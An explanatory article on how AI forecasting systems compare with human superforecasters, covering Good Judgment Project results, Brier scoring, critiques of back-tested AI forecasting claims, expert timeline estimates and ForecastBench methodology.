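# When AI will match superforecasters, and why elections are hard for machine learning to forecast

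## What is a superforecaster, and what would count as matching one?

A superforecaster is a person who ranked in the top group for accuracy in a forecasting tournament, where people give probabilities for future events and an organiser later scores them against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the title to the best 2% of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran from 2011 to 2015. Researchers now compare artificial intelligence with superforecasters. In July 2024 the election forecaster Nate Silver said that AI would need a decade or more to forecast as well as they do, and he called elections an unusually hard problem. The economist Tyler Cowen expected AI to match them within a few years. Who came closer depends on the evidence and on what "as well as" means, since it could refer to several quite different achievements.

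### Tetlock's tournaments

Tetlock turned to forecasting tournaments after a study, published in 2005, in which he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they struggled to beat even simple statistical models. The experts had little reason to try hard, however, because he had promised them anonymity and the exercise had no public winners or losers (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

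The next exercise had both. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid five university teams to find the best ways to get probabilities from a crowd and combine them. The questions were about world affairs, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012 or whether Serbia would be a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 such events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The project won every year. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

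The project was also an experiment, and Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe its design in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests, and 2,246 of them took part in the first year. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, to join a team of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market. They also randomly assigned them to 45 minutes of training in probability, to training in imagining scenarios, or to no training. At the end of the year, they took the five most accurate people from each of the twelve combinations and put these 60, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams for the second year. The superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in the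 ordinary teams, and answered more questions.

### The Brier score, and how far ahead the superforecasters were

IARPA judged accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

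Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while rounding up to 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.20. Some papers add together the squared error on "it happens" and the squared error on "it does not". That doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so the worst possible score is 2, and the scores need to be halved before they are compared with those on the 0-to-1 scale.

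*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) has the cleanest comparison of the groups. It compares two groups at a time on identical questions, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question resolved.

| Comparison | Questions | Brier score, first group | Brier score, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals and trained individuals | 191 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
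| Trained individuals and trained teams | 191 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 140 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 140 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Training helped a little and teamwork helped more. Both effects are fairly secure because forecasters were randomly assigned to these conditions. The gap between ordinary teams and superforecasters is larger but harder to interpret, because superforecasters were selected for their performance rather than at random and so had no control group. Some of the gap is talent they already had, but some may come from working with other talented people or from trying to live up to a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues left open how the same people would have done without the title.

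Luck explains rather little of the superforecasters' success. If the first year's winners had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the group did not show this decline two years in a row. Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Working in elite teams may have improved everyone's forecasts enough to hide the decline of those who had been lucky. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also found forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time" across a wider group of 743 participants.

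The project's best statistical method for pooling many people's forecasts beat the control group by 60% and rival teams by 40%. These well-known figures do not measure the accuracy of superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and collaborative working with improvements of about 10% each, and the pooling algorithms with a further 35% over a plain average.

The second claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022) traced this claim to a study that had no separate pool of superforecasters. The study compared the project's best method of pooling forecasts with a prediction market among analysts. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the simple average of its forecasters' predictions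 did notably worse. Superforecasters are a demanding standard, but nobody has shown that they are better than specialists on every subject.

### Calibration, and why a raw score means little

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a hundred events a 70% chance each, about seventy of them should occur. The volunteers were mostly well calibrated, but Mellers and colleagues found that when they declared an outcome certain during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

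Good calibration is not enough. Take a set of questions of which one in five resolves "yes". A forecaster who answers 20% to every one of them has perfect calibration and has told nobody anything. What is missing is resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to the events that will happen and low ones to those that won't. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

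Variability depends only on how often the events occur. For a base rate of one in five, it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is also the score of the forecaster who always says 20%. Superforecasters had better calibration and resolution than ordinary team members, and their greater resolution explained much of their lead.

About a fifth of the questions that Satopää and colleagues studied ended in a change from the status quo. Anyone who gave change a 20% chance on every question, without doing any research, could therefore have expected a score of about 0.16, which is better than the untrained volunteers' 0.19. The superforecasters scored 0.08, half of that 0.16. On a set of questions with a different base rate, 0.08 might be a poor score or an unreachable one.

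Timing matters just as much. Superforecasters' scores in the second year averaged 0.125 in a question's first week and 0.035 in its last (both halved from the published figures), because more was known by then. The better forecaster may also score worse on any single question. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 for untrained individuals.

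A comparison is fair only when everyone answers the same questions at about the same time. Peer scores account for this by measuring how much better or worse a forecaster did than others on the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and for AI systems, uses a peer score based on logarithms instead of squares. If a forecaster gave 75% to something that happened and everyone else gave 60%, the forecaster earns 100 × ln(0.75 / 0.60), or about 22 points. Zero means average accuracy, and higher is better. The median forecast of the site's users has averaged 12.9, which is roughly what a very good score looks like there. But a peer score depends on the competition, so 12.9 against a field of weak AI systems would be much less impressive.

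### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue the text it is given. On its own, it can use only what it learned before its training ended to forecast next month's events. Developers therefore put it inside a scaffold, a program that makes it search for news, split up the question, forecast several times and combine the answers. An AI system that enters a tournament this way is called a bot.

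The scaffold can be simple. The template bots that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025 generally did one search and then followed a prompt of about 30 lines. Before giving a forecast, the model had to write down how much time remained, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be "no" and one way it could be "yes". The prompt also included a reminder to lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The program ran this five times and submitted a combined forecast.

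The bot that won that quarter did more research. It wrote one report on the outside view (how often similar events have happened) and another on the inside view (what is particular to this case). It searched in six or seven steps and then took five forecasts from several different models.

The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers much of this. It trained them to find a comparison class, start from the base rate and average several estimates. According to Kokotajlo, when forecasters noted which of the training's principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts.

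Repeating a forecast also helps by reducing noise, which is scatter unrelated to the outcome. Satopää and colleagues split forecasting error into noise, bias (a consistent lean, such as expecting too much change) and lack of information. Compared with untrained individuals, superforecasters' lower noise reduced their expected Brier score by 23.5%, their lower bias by 15.0% and their better information by 8.1%. Noise is also the easiest of the three to remove by machine. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A bot that forecasts five times gets some of this benefit for very little money, but repetition won't remove a mistake the model makes on all five runs, which is one reason to mix models.

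How much the scaffold adds is uncertain. Metaculus concluded in 2025 that the choice of model mattered more, because its own plain bots kept finishing near the top when they ran on the newest models.

### What "matching" could mean

Parity means that AI forecasts are as accurate as those of a specified human group on a specified set of questions. Whether AI has reached parity depends heavily on the group, the questions and the margin of error.

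Start with the group. Suppose five forecasters answer two questions. The first event happens and the second does not.

| Forecaster | Event that happened | Event that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0.025 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 0.130 |
| C | 70% | 50% | 0.170 |
| D | 80% | 60% | 0.200 |
| E | 40% | 30% | 0.225 |
| Median of the five | 70% | 30% | 0.090 |

The median beats four of the five forecasters, and its score of 0.09 is well below their average of 0.15. This happens because people go wrong on different questions. D was badly off about the second event and E about the first, but neither outlier had much effect on the median. Forecaster A did better still, but nobody could have known that beforehand. If all five had made the same mistake, the median would have been wrong too.

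Suppose an AI system scores 0.12 on these questions. It has beaten four of the five people but lost to the median of their forecasts, so it would be accurate to say either that it outperforms the typical forecaster or that it falls short of the group. Matching a group is harder when its members are stronger. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small crowds of elite forecasters clearly beat crowds of less accurate people that were three times as large.

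Matching a group of forecasters who confer is different from matching forecasters who work alone. The original superforecasters argued in teams and kept revising their forecasts, and Mellers and colleagues report that how often people updated was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. A test that takes one forecast from each person on one day removes that advantage. ForecastBench, a running test of AI systems, uses a superforecaster baseline collected in 2024, whereas the professional forecasters Metaculus pays for its comparisons can see and discuss one another's forecasts before the platform takes the median.

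Statistical pooling can raise the human standard further. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) showed that averaged probabilities are usually too close to 50% and become more accurate when a formula moves them away from it. One reason they give is that a forecast near 0 or 100% has more room to err towards 50% than away from it, so random error tends to pull the average inwards. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm corrected for this by raising the group's odds to a power estimated from past results. For example, if the power were 2, a group forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) would become odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. An AI system that matches a group's raw median might still be less accurate than the same group's forecasts after this adjustment.

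The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of people. Some questions, such as next month's inflation rate, come with long data series, and a forecaster can answer them largely by studying how the series has behaved. Others, such as whether a particular government will fall, are close to unique. Warren Hatch, who runs Tetlock's forecasting company Good Judgment Inc., said in 2025 that he expected AI to excel at questions with plenty of data and people to keep their edge where data are sparse and judgement counts for more. Dan Gardner, who co-wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, quotes Hatch in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* and suspects he is right, but admits that he may be biased. Gardner adds that superforecasters have proven skill only a year or two ahead. Matching them would therefore not show that AI can forecast events in 2040, because there is no human record at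 that range to compare it with.

Researchers often call two forecasters tied, or statistically indistinguishable, when the gap between them is small enough for chance to explain. With few questions, chance can explain a large gap. Suppose the difference between an AI system's Brier score and a human group's varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, a plausible figure. Over 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is then about 0.04. An AI system that scored 0.11 against the superforecasters' 0.08 would count as indistinguishable from them, although its error was more than a third larger. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1,500 questions. At the end of 2024, the bots that Metaculus tested trailed the professionals by a gap just small enough for chance to explain. In each of the next two quarters, the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

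## How long did experts think it would take?

The best-known estimates come from the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players*, a conversation from July 22, 2024. Tyler Cowen asked Nate Silver how long it would be before an AI system could interview him for half an hour and then forecast the next presidential election better than he could. Silver answered that elections are an oddly hard problem and might take AI longer than most. Cowen then asked when AI would be as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters, and guessed three to four years himself, "closer to three, maybe even two". Silver said he would take the over, meaning he expected it to take longer. When Cowen asked whether that meant five years or 200, Silver said "15 or 20".

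Counted from that day, Cowen's estimate put parity in 2027 or 2028, with 2026 as an outside possibility, and Silver's put it between 2039 and 2044. Neither attached a probability to a date, as a forecasting tournament would have required, so nobody can score the guesses properly. Each range presumably covers the years the speaker thought most likely.

Cowen and Silver returned to the subject on July 23, 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies*. Cowen recalled Silver's estimate as "at least 10 to 15 years" and his own as two to three, both shorter than in the 2024 transcript. Silver did not correct him and said the estimate was "probably about right". Cowen changed his own estimate to one to two years, or 2026 to 2027, and called this the same prediction.

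Taken literally, Silver had brought his date forward by about five years. Ten to 15 years from the first conversation is 2034 to 2039, and from the second it is 2035 to 2040. But nothing else he said suggests a change of mind. He put the past year's AI progress at about the 40th percentile of his expectations, which is slightly slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* repeated the shorter figure in October 2025, giving Silver's estimate as 10–15 years and Cowen's as 1–2. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, had its own trend line, which pointed to late 2026. The slip makes little difference to whose estimate was closer, since even the shortest version of Silver's puts parity in 2034.

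More importantly, both men were talking about one superforecaster. As the example of five imaginary forecasters in the previous section showed, an AI system can beat most members of a group and still lose to the group's median. Later tests mostly compared AI with a group, so they set a higher bar than the podcast did. Neither man said which questions he had in mind, though Silver began one answer in 2025 by saying that it depended on how competitive the exercise was.

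### Silver's case for a long wait

Silver mainly argued that forecasting world events differs from the kinds of prediction that computers already do well. He said in 2024 that AI is surely already better than a person at working out which of several million people will answer a spam email and buy something. That problem has a fixed form and a huge number of past cases. Questions about politics or war are less structured, and Silver thought that life experience probably helps people answer them. He added that such questions are hard for people too, which weakens his argument, because AI only has to match human superforecasters.

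He also doubted that AI would keep improving as fast as enthusiasts expected. He suggested that language models might reveal more about the mathematical structure of language than about intelligence, and that AI might level off at the ability of a very smart generalist. AI at that level could still match superforecasters, who are mostly smart generalists themselves.

By the second conversation, AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Math Olympiad, as Cowen had suggested it might a year earlier. Silver was not persuaded that forecasting would follow. He said a maths problem is static, while a forecaster deals with a system whose inputs keep changing. He also suspected some teaching to the test, since developers had made the Olympiad a goal because success would bring prestige. Cowen replied that a test covers what people think is important, so teaching to it is reasonable.

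Silver's favourite comparison was poker, which he plays seriously. Language models were very bad at it in 2025. Programs called solvers play extremely well by calculating a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but even a strong computer can need minutes for a hand that a good player judges in seconds. Good players also depart from the solver's strategy when they spot a weakness in an opponent's game, and Silver thought language models would struggle to do this quickly.

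The comparison with poker has limits. Silver pointed out that developers had not trained these models on poker, so their poor play may be weak evidence of what they could learn. Tournament forecasters also usually have hours or days for each question, and no opponent is studying their habits to exploit them. Poker is a better model for prediction markets, where traders make money from one another's errors, which is why Silver cared how competitive the exercise was. In a market, he said, a B+ trader is often on the losing side. A forecaster almost as good as the best can have an excellent Brier score and still lose money on every trade.

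Silver's last argument was about skill that people cannot put into words. His partner is an artist with a very good eye, and Silver said that studying his partner's taste would probably raise his own understanding of art to a B+ at most. He wondered whether an AI system could train on a thought process.

### Cowen's case for a short one

Cowen thought superforecasters were easier to imitate than that. In 2025 he described them as disciplined people with good methods, but "not that impressive" and "not Einsteins". He suspected that if five of them wrote a five-page prompt for GPT-5, the OpenAI model due that summer, AI would already match superforecasters.

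Research on superforecasters gave some support to this. Satopää and colleagues had traced the largest part of their advantage to lower noise, which a program can easily imitate. But the Good Judgment Project's training had helped ordinary volunteers only a little, so the superforecasters' skill evidently involved more than a list of good habits.

Metaculus had already run something close to Cowen's experiment. Its template bots followed a short written method of this kind, and in the second quarter of 2025 bots still lost clearly to the professionals. Superforecasters might have written a better prompt, and GPT-5 was newer than any model those bots could use. But Metaculus found that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold, which suggests that the methods were not the main limit on AI forecasting. Cowen could therefore be right about the date even if he was wrong about the reason,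 because the instructions might have been good enough for some time and the models needed to improve before they could follow them well.

### FiveThirtyNine and the trouble with back-tests

Seven weeks after the first podcast, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, said it had built a bot that could already match superforecasters. The bot was called FiveThirtyNine, a play on FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Silver founded. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) quoted Silver's estimate of "15 or 20" years and presented the bot as a response to it.

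FiveThirtyNine was a simple scaffold around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The prompt described the model as superhuman at forecasting and had it search for news and opinion articles. The model summarised the facts, listed reasons for and against the event, and weighed them by strength. It then adjusted for the news media's bias towards negative and sensational stories, gave a tentative probability, checked it and produced a final one. It gave Donald Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election.

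The evidence was a back-test, a test on questions whose answers are already known. Phan and colleagues took 177 Metaculus events that had been settled after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and let the bot read only articles from before a certain date. The bot was 87.7% accurate, with a margin of 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The group argued that a bot that equals a crowd is superhuman, since crowds beat nearly all individuals.

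That 0.7-point gap amounts to about one question out of 177. Accuracy is also a crude measure, since it normally counts any forecast on the correct side of 50% as right, whether it was 51% or 99%. The technical report also gave Brier scores of 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd. But the bot scored 0.0934 only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities with a formula that corrects for habitual over- or underconfidence. Before the adjustment it scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

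In its September 2024 critique, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted in the same way. The question is fair because the Good Judgment Project had improved its own crowd's forecasts with a similar formula. FutureSearch also reported that another researcher, Halawi, had tried the bot on different questions and could not reproduce the result.

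The most general objection was leakage, which is when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster during a back-test. There are several ways this can happen:

- **Through the model.** A developer may go on training a model after its official cutoff date, so it may have read about events it is supposed to be predicting. Telling it to ignore what it knows is not a reliable cure.
- **Through the articles.** A web page can carry a January date and contain a paragraph that an editor added in March, or a sidebar of later headlines. FutureSearch warned that Google's date filter, which a different research team had relied on, is known to be unreliable.
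- **Through the search engine.** Its ranking reflects what people later found interesting. A search limited to the early weeks of a campaign may still put an obscure candidate at the top because that candidate went on to win.
- **Through the choice of questions.** Suppose a researcher in 2024 collects questions that already have answers, and one of them asks whether a certain minister will resign before 2030. The question can only be in the collection if the minister has resigned, since otherwise it would still be open.

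A little leakage would have been enough to produce the bot's lead. The lead in Brier score was 0.0018, or about 0.32 of total squared error over 177 questions. The bot's average error was 0.0934 per question, so learning the answers to three or four typical questions would account for the lead. One answer might be enough if the question was hard and the bot would otherwise have been badly wrong. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the test could not rule it out.

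FutureSearch declared an interest, since it builds AI forecasters and much of its work would be obsolete if a few prompts around GPT-4o were really superhuman. It also withdrew one of its criticisms of the paper after misreading it. Its wider argument holds up better, because it found different faults in three other papers from 2024 with similar claims. One of these, which Tetlock co-wrote, used 31 questions and called two forecasters equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. By that standard, the study's human crowd, which scored 0.19, was equivalent to someone who answered 50% to every question and scored 0.25. In the paper FutureSearch thought best, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, the AI system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, a larger gap than the title suggests.

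Phan and colleagues partly defended the word "superhuman" in the Center for AI Safety's announcement. They wrote that they meant roughly as accurate as a crowd, and they did not claim that the bot was better than people in every respect. They compared it to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on a standard test even though they misclassify some doctored pictures. They acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events and would treat Joe Biden as still running for president until it read otherwise. They relied on the date restriction to prevent leakage and make the comparison valid, but critics distrusted that restriction.

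*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) later argued against such back-tests in general, both because of leakage and because a good score may not carry over to real forecasting. Asking about events that have not happened yet removes leakage, but the results can take months. In 2024, FutureSearch estimated that AI could already beat average forecasters and even some experienced ones, but was very unlikely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users. The results of live tournaments the following year fit that estimate better than they fit the announcement.

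### What the expert panel expected

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the survey and also polls superforecasters and members of the public. In the fifth wave, which the Institute published on February 23, 2026, all three groups estimated when AI would beat ForecastBench's superforecaster baseline. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

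So superforecasters expected AI to match them sooner than the other groups did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) offers an explanation: many who gave an early date thought the target was a poor measure of forecasting skill. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a reason to play down an AI victory, but it quotes the panel's written answers at some length.

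Some panellists pointed out that AI does best on questions with plenty of numerical data, such as weather, sport and finance, and that ForecastBench has many of these. They expected AI to do worse on geopolitics, where data are sparse and context matters more. Others objected to the human baseline because the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024 and AI systems were now answering entirely different questions. The benchmark therefore has to adjust the scores for difficulty before comparing them, and each adjustment adds some uncertainty.

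One respondent expected an AI system to beat the superforecasters through luck, writing that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". ForecastBench tests many systems, with a new round every two weeks. Suppose every system is slightly worse than the superforecasters but has a 5% chance of beating them through luck. If 20 systems enter and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure would be lower because many systems use the same few models and make similar mistakes, but the best score among many systems still tends to overstate the winner's skill.

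One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard", because AI would need to be extremely well calibrated and avoid false confidence across many odd types of question.

Doubts about ForecastBench probably don't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the same order appeared on a question unrelated to forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, which asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster again said 2028 and the median expert 2030, while the public's median was 2037. Superforecasters seem to have expected faster progress on specific tests in general. They had also revised their views more than experts over the previous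 nine months. On Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance, superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

Medians also don't show how uncertain the experts were. In the survey's eighth wave, experts estimated when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all desk work, which is roughly how the survey defined artificial general intelligence. The median expert's middle estimate was 2050, but they typically put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance on after 2065. A date of 2030 for ForecastBench should not be read as a confident prediction for that year.

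If anything, progress has been faster than the panel's median forecasts. In the eighth wave, all three groups expected that by the end of 2026 the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success would take a person between three and four hours. A new model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed in July 2026, less than five months after the panel's estimates appeared. But the panel had forecast when AI would beat the baseline, not just tie with it statistically, so the superforecasters' estimate of 2028 could still be right.

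### The Metaculus crowd, and a superforecaster who changed his mind

The Metaculus Cup is a tournament of about fifty questions in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard. In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030.

The two forecasts together imply that the crowd expected bots to improve. Metaculus holds about three Cups a year, which leaves eleven from the summer of 2026 to the end of 2029. If a bot had a 15% chance of winning each one, the chance of at least one win would be 1 − 0.85¹¹, or about 83%. A 95% chance requires higher odds in later Cups.

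A win by a bot would not settle the question Silver and Cowen discussed. With only fifty questions, luck plays a large part in who comes first, so a bot that is only as good as the leading humans will sometimes win. But a bot could also match most superforecasters for years without ever coming first, because even a superforecaster has to beat the whole field to win.

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who writes about forecasting, wrote in 2025 that even the strongest language models were no match for top human forecasters on social and political topics. He doubted that they were the right tool, because they didn't seem able to produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge. On August 22, 2026, he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He still thought his earlier judgement had probably been true at the time, but he now considered AI close to top human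 performance. Language models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, which removed his main doubt, and bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first.

His reasons bear on Silver's argument about life experience. De Neufville agrees that AI has worse judgement than people and lacks the feel for how things tend to go that comes from living, but he now thinks this matters less than he had supposed. He argues that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do the analysis. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week, and it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. For one Cup question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans.

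If he is right, Silver correctly identified something people have and AI lacks, but overestimated how much a forecaster needs it. The argument is most convincing when there are records to search, and less so when a question has no useful precedents, because more research may then turn up very little and the forecaster has to rely on judgement.

De Neufville has a stake in the answer, since he works with Preseen, the AI forecasting company that built the bot in those examples and came third in the spring Cup. But he likens the Cups to exhibition matches that cannot prove the bots equal to the best people. He also says that bots are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make, and that they can't always open web pages that people can read. He is not the only strong forecaster to have changed his mind. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral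 Codex Ten, reported in July that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

*The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch's reply to Alexander, argued that the excitement had run well ahead of anything anyone had measured and called for a proper competition. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI will ever forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, although it could still match them. By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), published on December 1, reported live results in which Metaculus's professionals led the best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain.

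### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate into calendar years. The estimates are for different targets, so two people who gave different dates may still have agreed about how fast AI would improve.

| Who | When | What "match" meant | Estimate | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | July 2024 | As good as one superforecaster | Three to four years, "maybe even two" | 2027–2028, possibly 2026 |
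| Silver | July 2024 | As good as one superforecaster | 15 or 20 years | 2039–2044 |
| Phan and colleagues | September 2024 | As accurate as the Metaculus crowd in a back-test | Already achieved | 2024 |
| Cowen | July 2025 | As good as human superforecasters | One to two years | 2026–2027 |
| Silver | July 2025 | As good as human superforecasters | 10 to 15 years "probably about right" | 2034–2040, depending on the starting year |
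| Panel: superforecasters | February 2026 | Beat ForecastBench's 2024 superforecaster baseline | Median year | 2028 |
| Panel: experts | February 2026 | Beat ForecastBench's 2024 superforecaster baseline | Median year | 2030 |
| Panel: public | February 2026 | Beat ForecastBench's 2024 superforecaster baseline | Median year | 2033 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A bot wins a Metaculus Cup | 15% for summer 2026, 95% before 2030 | Very probably by the end of 2029 |
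| de Neufville | August 2026 | Close to top human performance | Already close | 2026 |

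## How is a date for parity calculated from test scores?

Cowen, Silver and the expert panel reached their dates by judgement, but the Forecasting Research Institute has calculated one from test scores. It plots the accuracy of successive AI models, draws a line through the scores and extends it until it meets the score of a group of superforecasters. The resulting date means little unless the scores are comparable, which depends on how ForecastBench works.

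### The questions

Every two weeks the institute issues 500 new yes-or-no questions about future events, which avoids the leakage that made FiveThirtyNine's back-test hard to trust. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One from September 2025 asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties over four months.

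The other half are dataset questions. A program writes these by filling in templates with data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than in an average 30 days of the previous year. A single dataset question can require forecasts for eight different dates, from a week to ten years ahead (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). The short-range forecasts are scored first, so they dominate the early results.

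The overall score is the average of a forecaster's market score and dataset score, so a small number of market questions has a lot of influence. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and these carried the same weight as 521 dataset questions.

The institute keeps one leaderboard for models without tools and another, the tournament leaderboard, for systems with any scaffold their developers choose. Most published comparisons with superforecasters use the tournament leaderboard, where the AI systems are also given each market question's price as it stood about ten days before their forecasts are due.

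### The human baselines

The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, which used 200 of the questions the AI systems answered. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public, who each answered 20 questions in a one-hour survey. They also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. The superforecasters first answered 20 questions each on their own. About halfway through, the researchers let them see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer extra questions. Each group's baseline is its median forecast on each question.

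The first results compared everyone on the same questions, using ordinary Brier scores. The best AI system was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

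The superforecasters' lead over both the public and the AI was too large to be explained by chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already beaten the public on dataset questions, but it did worse on market questions, even when it was given the market price.

An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, and some questions had only three. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the company uses at least 16 even on a basic job for a client. It also objects that the superforecasters did not work in teams, although the discussion stage gave them some of the benefit of teamwork. A larger group working in teams would probably have been harder for AI to match.

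ForecastBench's baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is harder to match than the single superforecaster Cowen and Silver had in mind. A parity date calculated from ForecastBench should therefore fall somewhat later than a date for matching one person.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

New models have to answer new questions, because they may have learned the answers to the old ones in training. If the new questions happen to be easier, a new model will look better than it is. The institute corrects for this with a difficulty adjustment, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out as a formula:

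Adjusted score = raw Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.10. One forecaster scores 0.06 on easy questions with a difficulty of 0.05, and another scores 0.14 on hard ones with a difficulty of 0.15. Their adjusted scores are 0.11 and 0.09, so the second forecaster ranks higher despite a worse raw score.

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who gave the market price on every question would get an adjusted score equal to the average difficulty, and could improve on that only by being more accurate than the market.

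Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. A question counts as hard if forecasters do worse on it than their results on other questions would suggest.

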